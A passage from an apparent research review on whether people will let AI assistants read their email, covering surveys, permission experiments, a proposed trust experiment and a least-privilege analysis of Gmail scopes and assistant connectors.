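The largest part of the survey was a vignette study. Each respondent read 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations, for example with an insurance company in China to personalise advertising. The software randomly chose seven details for each scenario: the recipient, its location, the purpose, which chats it received, whether the user knew or had consented, whether the chats were anonymous, and whether they still contained identifying information. Respondents then rated how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them, which gave 9,000 ratings on each scale. They disliked most of the scenarios,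 with average ratings of 37.6 for appropriateness and 67.3 for concern.

Keeping the user uninformed lowered appropriateness ratings by 4.2 points compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying information lowered them by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered them by 1.4. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out a large one.

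Tran and colleagues present this as evidence that consent matters, but respondents seem to have minded not being told more than not being asked. In a third set of scenarios, the company had told the user about the collection without asking permission, and respondents rated these only 0.4 points below the ones with consent, a difference well within chance. If the same holds for connected accounts, a company that announces a new use of someone's mail would lose much less goodwill than one that starts without telling them. But four points is a small effect on a scale where ratings typically varied by about 31.

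The paper lists a t statistic of −5.42 and a p-value of 0.60 beside that 0.4. These conflict, because a t statistic that large would be overwhelming evidence of an effect, while the p-value is no evidence of one. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives −0.52, so the p-value is right and someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The near-neutral scores for search results and product recommendations also have p-values below 0.01 beside t statistics of −1.2 and −1.6, which with 300 people correspond to p-values of about 0.23 and 0.11. Tran and colleagues correctly call those respondents ambivalent in the text. More seriously, the appropriateness figures for recipients in China and the European Union repeat those for a big technology company and a university computer scientist. The real estimates for location are therefore missing from the appropriateness results, though the ratings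 of concern also show no significant effect of location.

It is surprising that people wouldn't care whether their chats went to a hospital or an insurer. Tran and colleagues suggest that users may consider any sharing of chats a problem, whoever receives them. A more mundane explanation may be the layout of the scenarios. Each one opened with the recipient, location and purpose, and ended with three short sentences about consent, anonymity and identifying information. Only those last three details had an effect. In a pilot, the researchers required people to spend at least five seconds on each scenario, which was about fifty words long. The survey took notably longer with this rule, so a fair number of people must have been reading faster without it. Participants disliked the rule, and the researchers dropped it. Someone skimming thirty nearly identical paragraphs may well have looked mainly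 at the endings.

People who see no difference between recipients of their chats might still care a lot about which company reads their inbox and why.

### How many people have connected an account

In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened a nearly representative sample of 3,270 British adults and found that 36 percent used a chatbot at least once a week. They analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users. Of those who used chatbots at work, 6.3 percent had given one access to their email, and the share for leisure use was 5.8 percent. Slightly more had connected a calendar, at 8.0 percent for work and 6.7 percent for leisure. Counting every kind of program, including office software and code editors, 23.6 percent had connected something at work and 15.6 percent in their leisure time.

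The 94 percent who hadn't connected an account didn't all refuse to. In mid-2024 Google was still a year and a half away from launching Personal Intelligence, and many of these people had probably never been invited to connect anything. The figure of about 6 percent looks consistent with the reluctance that Tran and colleagues found a year later, but to measure refusal, a survey would need to record who received the offer.

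People who had connected an account were not noticeably less worried than the rest. Grosse and Ebert tested whether concern about privacy and security, in general or about chatbots, predicted giving a chatbot access to other programs. At work, the only significant predictor was whether the employer allowed chatbots. None of the factors reliably predicted access in leisure time. People may also connect an account without understanding the terms. More than half of the 906 respondents didn't know that companies could use their inputs to improve a model, and 76.5 percent weren't sure whether they could opt out.

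By 2026 the offer was much more visible. Techyes reports that in May, at Google's annual I/O conference, Woodward said of Personal Intelligence, "Millions of people are using it every single day." Actual use is better evidence than survey answers about willingness, but it is difficult to turn "millions" into a rate.

At the same event, Google's chief executive said the Gemini app had more than 900 million monthly users (Pichai, 2026, transcript in *I/O 2026*). If five million people used Personal Intelligence every day, they would be about half a percent of the app's monthly users. Fifty million would be nearly 6 percent, but Google would probably have announced a figure in the tens of millions. By August the app had a billion monthly users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), so the share would have fallen unless use of the feature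 had grown too.

That calculation is unfair to Google. It divides daily users by monthly ones, and many people who connect an account won't open Gemini every day. The feature began as a test for paying subscribers in the United States, so a large part of the 900 million may never have been able to turn it on. Google was also extending a version in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, to nearly 200 countries without a subscription, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026*, but Woodward didn't make clear whether he was counting that version. Some people also let Gemini read their mail without the new feature. Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that this was already possible before the launch.

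Other things could inflate the count. Woodward didn't define "using", and personalisation is on by default in new chats, so someone who connected Gmail in February and asks for a pancake recipe in May might count as a daily user. Google also requires a connection for some other features. Subscribers who want Daily Brief, a morning digest of their mail and calendar, must first connect their Google apps, according to Google's *Catch up on 12 major I/O 2026 moments*. A rise in connections will therefore partly reflect how much people like the features that require them, and people may like those features while still disliking the access.

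Google's executives describe strong demand. Woodward called the option to connect apps "a top user request" when he launched it. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, claimed in *Evolving expectations of what's possible*, a talk to privacy professionals, that "people are asking for more personalized experiences". He also said that people want to be "in the driver's seat". Neither executive gave figures. Both claims of demand may be true, because the people who write in about a feature are mostly those who want it. Walker explained that Google starts with a limited set of trusted testers and uses feedback to decide what comes next, but people who volunteer to test a personal assistant are unlikely to be reluctant to share their email.

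The surveys and Google's claims conflict less than they seem to. If only 8 percent of a billion monthly users were willing to connect their email, that would be 80 million people. Google could hear from many enthusiasts and have its millions of daily users even if most people preferred not to connect.

### What people think of access they have already granted

People who have let an outside app into their Google account are much calmer about it than Tran and colleagues' respondents were about the idea of doing so. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) surveyed 432 Google users for *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*. Of these, 214 returned to install a browser extension that read the list of apps with access to their account, so the researchers could ask about those apps. Among the 214, 143 had at least one outside app connected, typically three.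 The study predates ChatGPT, and the apps included games, calendar tools and mail programs.

The researchers examined six common permissions. For five of them, more than 70 percent of participants were not concerned or only slightly concerned. One of the five let an app read, compose, send and permanently delete all of a person's Gmail, and participants rated it the most necessary of the six. They worried most about a permission to see their "personal info", which usually exposes far less than the Gmail permission. Several found the phrase "personal info" confusing because it doesn't specify which information it covers.

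Everyone who answered these questions had already given the app access, so the results exclude people who would never connect a mailbox. Most of Tran and colleagues' respondents had presumably not given a chatbot such access. The app also had a clear need for it, since a mail program can't work without mail. Low concern in this group therefore doesn't rule out widespread refusal among people who see a general offer of "more personalized responses".

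Balash and colleagues suggest another reason for users' lack of concern: people's trust in Google extends to the apps that ask for access through it. One participant reasoned that an app "must be okay since it partnered with Google", although there was no such partnership. If this is common, ChatGPT and Claude benefit whenever a user reaches Google's consent screen. The evidence is thin, because the researchers found this reasoning in only seven answers about outside apps. Others had not thought about it, including one who said, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

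The study is most useful as a check on people's memory. In the first survey, 203 participants answered "no" or "unsure" when asked whether they remembered giving an outside app access to their Google account. The extension showed that 52 of the 95 who returned for the second survey had given such access. Self-reports of connected accounts can be far too low, so Grosse and Ebert's 6 percent may be too low as well.

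It is hard to judge how much too low the survey figures are. The most common permission that Balash and colleagues recorded was for Google Play Games, and people can more easily forget that a puzzle game can save scores than that a chatbot can read their mail. People also overreport. Grosse and Ebert had to exclude 43 people who said during screening that they used a chatbot every week but said in the main survey that they didn't use one.

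Answers about reasons have a similar weakness. When Balash and colleagues listed the factors that Google advises people to consider before granting access, 83 percent of participants with connected apps agreed that they had considered security. In the first survey, which let people describe their considerations in their own words, 33 mentioned security and 31 said they had considered nothing. People may agree that they considered a listed factor because it sounds sensible, so the researchers treat such answers as an upper limit on what people do.

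Self-report is better evidence of whether people mind something, and Tran and colleagues' respondents plainly disliked the idea of OpenAI reading their email. But people can dislike access without thinking less of whoever asks for it. None of these researchers measured what people thought of an assistant before and after it asked for access, so the surveys can't show that the request itself changed anyone's opinion.

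Stated concern also poorly predicts what people do about access they have granted. Balash and colleagues asked participants which apps they would keep. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about six times lower if the participant had used it in the past month, and about six times lower if they found its access beneficial. Worry about the access made no significant difference. Concern didn't predict access in Grosse and Ebert's sample either. Unlike Balash and colleagues' sample, it included people who had never connected anything, who might be the most worried.

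Only about one in five participants reviewed their connected apps at least once a year. After seeing the list of these apps during the study, about half said they would change their settings, and 43 percent of those with connected apps wanted to remove at least one. Some were surprised to learn that deleting an app from their phone had not removed its access to their Google account.

Many wanted finer control than Google gave them. Of the 214, 89 percent wanted to be able to mark particular emails, contacts or calendar events as off limits to outside apps, and 53 percent wanted apps to ask for approval every time. A few were thinking about scope creep, including one participant who planned to check whether any app had "got more access without saying anything". Yet only 48 percent of those with connected apps said they had considered, before granting access, whether the app would notify them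 if something changed, the lowest share for any of the five factors on Google's list.

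## Experiments on what people will let an assistant read

Surveys can show that people dislike the idea of a chatbot reading their email, but experiments are better at showing what would change their minds, because experimenters can vary one detail of a request and see whether the answer changes. Some of the most useful experiments are about phone apps, which requested access to people's locations and address books more than a decade before assistants requested access to their email.

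### What bothered phone users

In 2012, Android apps listed their permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012), in *Expectation and Purpose*, paid 179 Android users to judge 134 combinations of a popular app and a kind of data, such as a flashlight app and the phone's location. For each combination, twenty people learned only that the app took the data, then said whether they had expected this and rated their comfort from −2 to +2. The researchers told another twenty people why the app took the data, having worked out the reason by tracing what the app did with it.

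People tended to be more comfortable with access they expected. Across the combinations, the share of people who expected the access and the average comfort rating correlated at 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Averages usually correlate more strongly than individual answers, so this figure exaggerates how well one person's surprise predicts that person's discomfort. Only 5 percent expected the flashlight app to use their approximate location, and the average comfort rating was −1.25. One participant who loved the app wrote, "now I know it access my location, I may delete it."

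People were more comfortable with an app reading their data when they knew why. Average comfort rose from 0.16 to 0.66 for the contact list and from −0.10 to 0.47 for the phone's identification number. The gains for location were smaller overall, but a dictionary app had one of the biggest. People rated its use of their location at −0.83 before the researchers explained that it showed words people nearby were looking up, and at 0.80 afterward. Most people had assumed the app used their location for advertising.

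These participants judged apps from descriptions. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, instead lent 36 people modified phones for a week, logged every time an app used a permission, and took occasional screenshots. Afterwards they showed participants what had been on the screen at the time of 423 requests. Participants would have blocked 149 of these, or 35 percent. They objected to 79 of the 149 because they thought the data was irrelevant to the app's purpose. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am." They objected to another 49 because the data was private, whether or not the app needed it.

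People who found the requests more unexpected wanted to block more of them, though the correlation was only moderate (−0.39). Participants would have blocked 43 percent of requests from apps running out of sight and 29 percent from apps they could see. Their answers to standard questions about privacy concern didn't predict what they would block. The type of data didn't predict it either, once the researchers accounted for the person, the app and its visibility.

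Participants made all of these judgments in hindsight. When they tried to pick the requested permission from five options, they were right in only 24 percent of the cases they wanted to block, barely better than guessing. So some of them objected to requests they had misunderstood until the researchers explained them.

Wijesekera and colleagues also objected to asking users only once, as iPhones did. A person may sensibly allow an app to use some data when it first asks, then be surprised that the app keeps using it in other situations. They couldn't recommend asking every time either, because apps checked the most sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes a compromise in which the phone allows appropriate requests, refuses inappropriate ones and asks the user only about those it can't classify. Researchers now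 propose a similar approach for AI assistants.

### Needed data, and data people think is needed

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, had 203 Americans imagine they were training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 permission questions about tasks such as booking a flight. For each item of data, they chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". In five questions, the researchers added data the task didn't need. They also warned participants in every question that the assistant might collect too much, and began the study with questions about privacy to make people wary.

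For work tasks involving an email tool, participants chose "always share" in 27.7 percent of decisions and "yes, but ask me next time" in 53.6 percent. They refused for the time being in 8.3 percent and permanently in 10.4 percent. They chose "always share" more often for calendars (43.8 percent) and less often for cloud storage (22.6 percent).

Participants agreed to about 81 percent of the email requests, whereas the answer from survey respondents in the previous section was close to a flat no. Much of the difference probably comes from the question. These participants decided whether to share particular items, such as meeting details or a sender's address, for a particular task, rather than a whole mailbox. The assistant was also imaginary, and nobody's actual mail was involved. The most popular answer was permission for one occasion, which Google's consent screen doesn't offer.

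Wu and colleagues also asked participants to select the data the assistant would need for a task. The researchers could then compare each person's selection with their own, taken from a specification of what each tool required.

| Participant thought the data was | Researchers considered it | Always share | Share, but ask next time | Total shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | 41.8% | 47.1% | 88.9% |
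| Needed | Not needed | 30.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% |
| Not needed | Needed | 31.1% | 36.0% | 67.1% |
| Not needed | Not needed | 16.6% | 21.0% | 37.6% |

People were much more likely to share data if they thought the task required it. They shared unneeded data 78 percent of the time when they thought it was needed and 38 percent of the time when they didn't. When people thought the data was needed, actual need made less difference. They shared 89 percent of what the task required and 78 percent of what it didn't. An assistant that can make a request look relevant will therefore usually get the data, even if the task doesn't require it.

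Wu and colleagues interpret the 78 percent as a sign that users tend to believe the assistant even when it is wrong. That may be so, but the participants had themselves selected this data as needed, and they could have made that mistake without the assistant's influence. It is odder that, more than a third of the time, people shared data that they and the researchers agreed was unnecessary (the last row of the table). Some of this data was probably too mundane to protect. For example, participants shared the name of a workspace (the sort of label that the office messaging program Slack uses) in 88.9 percent of the cases where the task didn't call for it.

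Granting access to data that a task doesn't need is called over-permissioning, and 97 percent of participants did it at least once. Ninety-one percent also withheld something a task needed. They withheld a child's name 65 percent of the time and passport information 54 percent of the time. Nobody got every decision right. The paper also states that 90 percent of participants over-shared in at least 15.4 percent of requests, and that 18.7 percent of them made the right decision for at least 90 percent of the data. Those figures can't be shares of the same total, because someone who over-shares 15.4 percent of the time can be right at most 84.6 percent of the time. Over-permissioning was common, but it is unclear how often a typical person did it.

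One result partly addresses whether a bad request changes how people see the assistant. In the ordinary questions, 68 percent of participants chose "never share" at least once. In the questions that included unneeded data, 79 percent did, even though there were only a third as many of these questions. Wu and colleagues conclude that people become less willing to grant permissions when an assistant makes a mistake. But the count includes refusals of the unneeded items themselves, so participants may have refused only those and thought no worse of the assistant. To detect a loss of trust, the researchers would need to check whether participants also became less willing to share data that the next task did need.

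### How far software can guess the answers

Asking about every item would soon exhaust people, so Wu and colleagues built a program that predicts what a user would say. It gives a language model the user's earlier decisions, along with suggestions from collaborative filtering, which shops use to recommend products by finding customers with similar histories. Its predictions were correct 85.1 percent of the time overall, and 94.4 percent of the time when it was limited to the highest-confidence quarter of requests.

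The test left out "ask me next time" answers, which were more than half of the total, so it measured only how well the program predicted the choices of people who had already made up their minds. Of the remaining answers, 69.3 percent were "always share" and the rest were "never share", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69.3 percent. Wu and colleagues' program scored 66.9 percent without any earlier decisions from the user, which is worse, and 77.7 percent with decisions from just one to four earlier tasks. With the full history, it would still have shared 15.2 percent of the items that people never wanted to share.

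Other researchers have found the task harder. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) reports that a language model given people's statements about privacy matched their decisions on phone permissions 70.42 percent of the time. Flemings and Annavaram (2026), in *PrivacySim*, tested nine models on answers from five studies, including those of Wu and Tran, without showing the models any of a person's earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4 percent of the answers, which is better than chance because most of the studies offered four or five options. Information about a person's stated attitudes to privacy often improved predictions less than information about their experience with AI.

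The phone study found much the same about stated attitudes. The permissions people have already granted seem to predict what they will allow next better than their stated level of worry does.

### Does purpose matter to users?

Wu and colleagues' participants shared much more data when they thought the task required it. This seems to conflict with Tran and colleagues' finding that ratings didn't detectably change when they varied the stated purpose in their survey vignettes.

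The two studies treated purpose differently. Tran and colleagues described what an outside organisation would do with someone's chats, such as train AI models, fight terrorism or personalise advertising, none of which the user had requested. Wu and colleagues asked whether the user's own request could go ahead without the data. A person who already dislikes having their chats shared at all might have no strong preference among the organisation's purposes but care a great deal about whether their own request needs the data. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, similarly found that people cared whether an agent's action was what they had wanted, as well as whether they had allowed it.

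This can't be the whole explanation, because phone users did care what companies did with their data. For all four kinds of data that Lin and colleagues studied, people were least comfortable when an app used the data for advertising or market analysis. These apps differed from the others in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but the result would be hard to explain if people didn't care about a company's purposes.

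Another possibility is that perceived need has no effect on sharing. Wu and colleagues didn't assign beliefs about what was needed, and a trusting participant may both select more data as necessary and share more of it. Stated reasons do have an effect. In the phone research, Lin and colleagues decided at random who would learn the purpose, and learning it raised comfort by between 0.25 and 0.57 points on average. But they compared a stated reason with none, whereas Tran and colleagues always stated one. Some of the benefit seems to come from ending the uncertainty. For a weather app, a compass and an app that finds cheap petrol, people who correctly guessed why the app used their location were still less comfortable than people who had been told. If any plausible reason reassures people, replacing one reason with another might change little, which would fit the survey.

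Attention may matter too. The survey's respondents could easily have skimmed past the purpose, while Lin and colleagues' participants spent about a minute on each app and had the purpose in the sentence just before the rating.

The different meanings of purpose and the difference in attention are probably enough to explain the conflict. People seem more willing to hand over data that serves what they are trying to do, and more comfortable when they are given a reason than when they are not. It is uncertain whether they distinguish between the other uses a company might make of their mail. A better test would describe the same mailbox and company to everyone, vary both whether the user's task needs the mail and what the company does with it afterwards, and ask each person only three or four questions.

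### When the agent already has the data

Most of these studies measured whether people would share. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since revised) instead measured what people thought of an agent that already had their details. The 450 American participants imagined either a weekly meeting with two colleagues or a discussion with relatives about a family trip. The conversation took place in a group chat, where an AI agent spoke for the participant and software played the other two people.

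Beforehand, participants supplied real details about themselves. Some were ordinary, such as last week's work or a hotel budget. Three were things they wouldn't want the colleagues or relatives to know, and the researchers suggested examples such as a therapy appointment or credit card debt. The researchers formatted these details as notes in the Notion app and entries in Google Calendar, as if the agent had read them from connected accounts.

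They then divided participants at random into nine groups of 50, in a 3 × 3 design. The agent had either all of the details, only those that the participant hadn't marked as private, or none. It asked for approval either before every message, only when a second AI model detected something sensitive, or never. After the chat, participants rated their privacy concern and their trust on seven-point scales. The trust questions included whether the agent was deceptive and whether participants were suspicious of its intent.

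Among people whose agent always asked, those whose agent had no access were much less concerned than those whose agent had access to everything (β = −2.07, or about two points on the scale). They also trusted their agent more (β = 0.97).

These numbers reflect more than the effect of access. Every participant in the full-access groups saw the agent put at least one of their secrets into a message, and the average was 2.4. (If the agent always asked, the secret appeared in a draft that the participant could still edit.) Someone who watches an agent prepare to tell their aunt about their debts has more reason to distrust it than if it only knew about them.

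When the agent always asked, people whose agent had only the ordinary details trusted it 0.88 points more than those whose agent had full access, and almost as much as those whose agent had no access. People seem to have lost trust in the agent mainly because of the secrets. Concern was about 0.7 points higher with the ordinary details than with no access, but the researchers didn't test that difference, and it is near the limit of what chance could produce.

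That is encouraging for an assistant that reads only what it needs, but the secrets in a mailbox aren't marked. These participants had also written every item themselves, knowing an agent would use it, and none received a request they could refuse while continuing to chat.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, found that people were less tolerant of names and other identifying details when a person's AI agent shared them than when the person did. Each of the 169 participants considered messages that disclosed private information in more or less detail. The study tested what an agent shares, not what it reads, but Zhang and colleagues' participants were also reacting to an agent that shared information.

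### Why an occasional pause did better than constant approval

When the agent had full access, participants were 0.79 points less concerned about one that paused only at sensitive points than about one that asked before every message, and they trusted it 0.49 points more. Adding the coefficients that Zhang and colleagues report gives each group's level of concern relative to the group whose agent had full access and always asked.

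| The agent asked | Full access | Only ordinary details | No access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every message | 0 | −1.39 | −2.07 |
| Only at sensitive points | −0.79 | −1.45 | −1.04 |
| Never | −0.23 | −1.75 | −1.44 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived control, the feeling that one can decide who gets one's information and what happens to it. People whose agent paused at sensitive points scored 0.48 points higher on a five-point scale of control than people whose agent always asked, although they had approved fewer messages. In the researchers' statistical model, this greater feeling of control lowered concern by 0.23 points and raised trust by 0.20. The researchers suggest that constant requests for approval tire people and shift responsibility onto them, while a well-timed request gives them a meaningful decision to make.

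Tiredness seems an unlikely explanation after five short messages. People may instead have judged the agent by when it paused. An agent that handles "hello" on its own but stops at a debt seems to know what matters to the user, while one that asks about both in the same way gives no sign that it can distinguish them. Participants in every condition saw the same warnings about sensitive content, so people with the always-asking agent had some of this evidence too, but it would have been easier to overlook among all the approvals. We can't separate these explanations using this experiment. Participants also rated their control and their trust in the same questionnaire, and people who like an agent may report more control because they like it.

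The table also shows that pausing did not always reduce concern. The difference in concern between full access and no access was 0.24 points with the pausing agent, compared with 2.07 with the always-asking one. More than half of that reduction came from people whose agent had no access (right-hand column), who were about a point more concerned if their agent was the pausing kind. An agent with nothing private to disclose has no reason to pause, so it was presumably sending all its messages without asking. For someone deciding whether to connect an account, the relevant gain is the 0.79-point drop in concern with full access.

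The evidence that pausing protected people better is weak. With full access, 68 percent of people with the pausing agent noticed that its messages contained something sensitive, compared with 62 percent with the always-asking agent and 58 percent with the one that never asked. Each group had 50 people, so the pausing agent's lead over the always-asking agent was three people. Of the 34 who noticed with the pausing agent, 28 removed at least one sensitive item, as did 30 of the 31 who noticed with the always-asking agent. Slightly more people therefore removed something sensitive when the agent always asked, even though they felt less in control.

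A pausing agent must also recognise what its user considers private. The detection model rarely raised a false alarm, but it missed about one in six messages with sensitive content. People who experienced a missed warning trusted the agent 0.58 points less. The misses were not randomly assigned, but lower trust after a miss is what one would expect.

### The missing experiment

None of this settles whether the request itself changes how people view a chatbot. A search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no experiment that measured people's opinions of the same chatbot before and after it asked to connect an account. Such an experiment may exist in journals or older work.

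Several studies come close to testing how a request for account access affects trust in a chatbot. *Managing Personal Privacy*, a study of Android users, cites earlier evidence that people find data collection for an unexpected purpose creepy and lose trust as a result, though that evidence concerns collecting data, not asking for access. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that students withdrew trust from a general-purpose agent when the scope of its actions didn't match what they had authorised, but they were reacting to actions it had already taken, not to a request. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust before and after using a chatbot, and the average rose from 3.57 to 3.85. However, the first rating was about AI in general and the second was about that chatbot, so the rise could simply mean that people prefer a chatbot they have used to the idea of AI. The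 chatbot also didn't ask for access to an account.

The missing experiment could use an ordinary chatbot and two tasks. Everyone would ask for a limerick and ask about something they had recently ordered, in random order. Between or after the tasks, the chatbot would show one of four messages:

- an invitation to connect Gmail, straight after the question about the order;
- the same invitation, straight after the limerick;
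- a reminder about how the company handles data, with no invitation;
- an invitation to try a feature that needs no personal data, such as a new voice.

The two Gmail groups would see identical wording and do identical tasks, so any difference between them would come from whether the request suited the moment. The other two messages would show the effects of mentioning data and of advertising anything. People who tapped "Connect" would learn that the feature wasn't available yet, and the researchers would never receive their mail. That would avoid the problem in Zhang and colleagues' study, where full access always came with a leak. Offering an unavailable feature is a small deception, which the researchers would have to explain afterwards.

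Participants would rate the chatbot using the same questions before the message and after both tasks. Half should skip the first rating, because an early questionnaire about trust may itself make people wary. Everyone would then talk to the chatbot about money or health, and research assistants who didn't know which message each person had seen would count the personal details in each conversation.

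The study would need only about 220 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 0.3 points in trust ratings. This assumes ratings would vary as much as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the standard deviation was about 1.13 points, judging by their published error estimates. If people's first and second ratings correlated at 0.7, adjusting for the first would reduce the number needed to about 115 per group, counting only people who gave both.

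The harder problem is finding people who haven't yet been invited to connect their accounts. By late 2026 many regular users of ChatGPT and Gemini have already seen such an invitation, so researchers can't measure how they treated the chatbot before it. Testing a new chatbot in a short session doesn't solve this, because after twenty minutes people haven't come to know it as a companion that sees only what they tell it. OpenAI and Google are in a better position to run the experiment because they decide when each user sees the invitation. Either company could delay it for a random group of new users, let them get used to the chatbot for a few months, and compare how both groups talk to it afterwards.

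## How much access deployed assistants take, measured against least privilege

Participants in the permission study by Wu and colleagues often misjudged which data a task needed, and they shared data based on what they thought it needed. Computer security has a test of need that doesn't depend on users' beliefs. Under the principle of least privilege, set out by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job requires. The principle is mainly meant to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it applies to programs that everybody trusts as well as to suspicious ones.

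An operation here is one action on one item, such as reading a particular email. A task needs a set of operations, T, and a grant of access allows a set, A. The grant is sufficient if A includes everything in T, and its excess is everything in A that isn't in T. Under least privilege, an assistant should get the sufficient grant with the smallest excess.

### One flight, 40,000 messages

Suppose someone with 40,000 messages in Gmail asks an assistant when their flight leaves, and only the airline's confirmation email has the answer. The assistant must search for that email and have permission to read it. The user could give the assistant access in at least five ways.

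| Arrangement | What it opens | Unneeded messages | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mailbox access | Every message, plus sending and permanent deletion | 39,999 | Yes |
| Read-only access | Every message | 39,999 | Yes |
| Headers only | Sender, subject and date of every message | 39,999, without their text | Only if the subject line gives the time |
| A search the user approves each time | The matching messages, say 12 | 11 | Yes, if the search is good |
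| Forwarding the one email | That email | 0 | Yes, but the user has to find it |

Read-only access stops the assistant from sending or deleting email, the actions that could cause the most obvious accidents. But the assistant can still read the whole mailbox, 99.9975 percent of which it doesn't need. Access to headers alone exposes less, but airlines usually put the departure time in the body of the email. Headers also reveal everyone who has written to the user in ten years, with subject lines such as "Your biopsy appointment", which is a lot to disclose when they may not contain the answer.

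The approved search looks like the best compromise, but the figure of 11 counts only the unneeded messages that reach the model. In current products the assistant's own software asks for the approval, while the token that Google issued still gives access to the whole mailbox, so the company could fetch the other 39,988 messages. Users who worry about the model's mistakes will care about the 11 messages, but the 39,988 will matter to those who distrust the company.

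Forwarding the email gives the assistant no excess access, but it is nearly useless for this question, because anyone who has found the email can read the time themselves. Forwarding makes more sense for a bigger task, such as working out when to leave for the airport.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines privacy as the ability to decide "whether, when, and to whom" personal information is released. Users make all three decisions for each email they forward. If they grant read-only access instead, they agree once to let the company have every message, and the assistant's software determines when each one is released.

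### What Gmail lets a company ask for

A company can only request the scopes that Google has defined. Google lists 14 for Gmail and sorts them by sensitivity.

| Scope | What it allows | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| mail.google.com | Read, write, send and permanently delete all mail | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send, without immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings | Restricted |
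| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send | Restricted |
| gmail.insert | Add messages to the mailbox | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic | See and change settings and filters | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.sharing | Manage sensitive settings (administrators only) | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Send mail | Sensitive |
| gmail.labels | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
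| Four add-on scopes | View messages, view headers, or draft and send, while the user has an add-on in use | Two sensitive, two non-sensitive |

None of the scopes is described as limiting access by sender, date or label. Even "gmail.labels" only lets an app edit the labels themselves. The smallest ordinary scope that reliably works for the flight question is "gmail.readonly", which lets the app read 39,999 more messages than it needs.

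Gmail's add-on scopes come closest to least privilege. Add-ons are small programs that run inside Gmail, and these scopes apply only while the user is running one or interacting with it. Google rates viewing messages "when you interact with the add-on" as non-sensitive, and viewing them whenever the add-on "is running" as sensitive. So Google treats access as less risky when it depends on the user's actions. But an assistant that answers questions in its own app, while Gmail is closed, can't rely on these scopes.

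Google also puts reading a mailbox in a higher category than sending from it. Companies that store data from this "restricted" category on their servers, or transmit it, must pass a security assessment. The ranking fits the concerns of people who refuse to connect their email, though it reflects how much data a scope exposes, not how badly a stray message could embarrass someone.

Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, partly because users "more readily grant access to limited, clearly described scopes." It offers no figures for this, but the experiments on need and purpose are consistent with it. Narrower scopes cover everything except deleting mail immediately and permanently, which an assistant hardly ever needs to do, so Google tells developers to request full access only for that purpose.

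### What the products take

Looking up a flight takes about two of the 24 tools in Anthropic's Gmail connector, one to search and one to read. Judging by Google's list of scopes, read-only access is enough for the six tools that only search, read or list. Moving mail to the trash needs at least "gmail.modify", and setting up a filter needs "gmail.settings.basic". If Anthropic requests these scopes together when a user first connects, someone who only wants to look up flights also grants permission to send mail and change filters. Anthropic could avoid this by requesting the wider scopes when the user first asks for something that needs them.

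Perplexity, an AI search company that makes the Comet browser, also describes its access broadly. A forum thread, *Perplexity and Comet browser-privacy considerations*, quotes a privacy policy from before Comet's general release. Under that policy, users who sync an email account or calendar give Perplexity access to their contacts and to information from their messages and appointments, including the content. Answering the flight question doesn't require access to contacts. But a privacy policy tends to describe the most a company might receive, so this passage can't show which scopes Comet requests from any one user.

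Excess access was common in software before assistants. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one security vendor's finding that accounts in cloud systems used 1 percent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, where programmers store code, had more access than they needed. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one project, which requires two read-only tools. But a common type of GitHub token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the programmer can open.

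GitHub also offers a token that can only read one project, while Gmail users have no equivalent choice. With the narrower token, the programmer would grant almost no excess access, so the problem is partly that they chose the wrong one.

### When there is no smallest grant

Sometimes neither of two grants is smaller than the other. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) checked how often grants can be ranked, using Google's and Microsoft's published tables of what each permission allows. One scope counts as smaller than another if the other allows everything it does and more. By this test, "gmail.readonly" is smaller than "gmail.modify", but "gmail.readonly" and "gmail.send" can't be ranked because each allows something the other doesn't. Among Gmail's 14 scopes, Xu found a group of seven in which no two can be ranked.

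Being unable to rank two scopes is harmless when they are for different tasks. It becomes a problem when two grants that can't be ranked are each sufficient for the same task, and neither contains a smaller sufficient grant. Xu generated tasks by grouping related operations in the tables, such as everything an app can do with one type of record. Of 2,822 Google tasks, 3.2 percent had no single smallest grant. For Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services, the share was 29.8 to 33.3 percent, depending on the kind of authorisation. The 33.3 percent figure is for personal accounts and comes from only 24 tasks.

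One of Xu's examples is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's database service for businesses. Two grants would do:

- the BigQuery scope, which allows 286 operations across 10 services, 144 of which change something;
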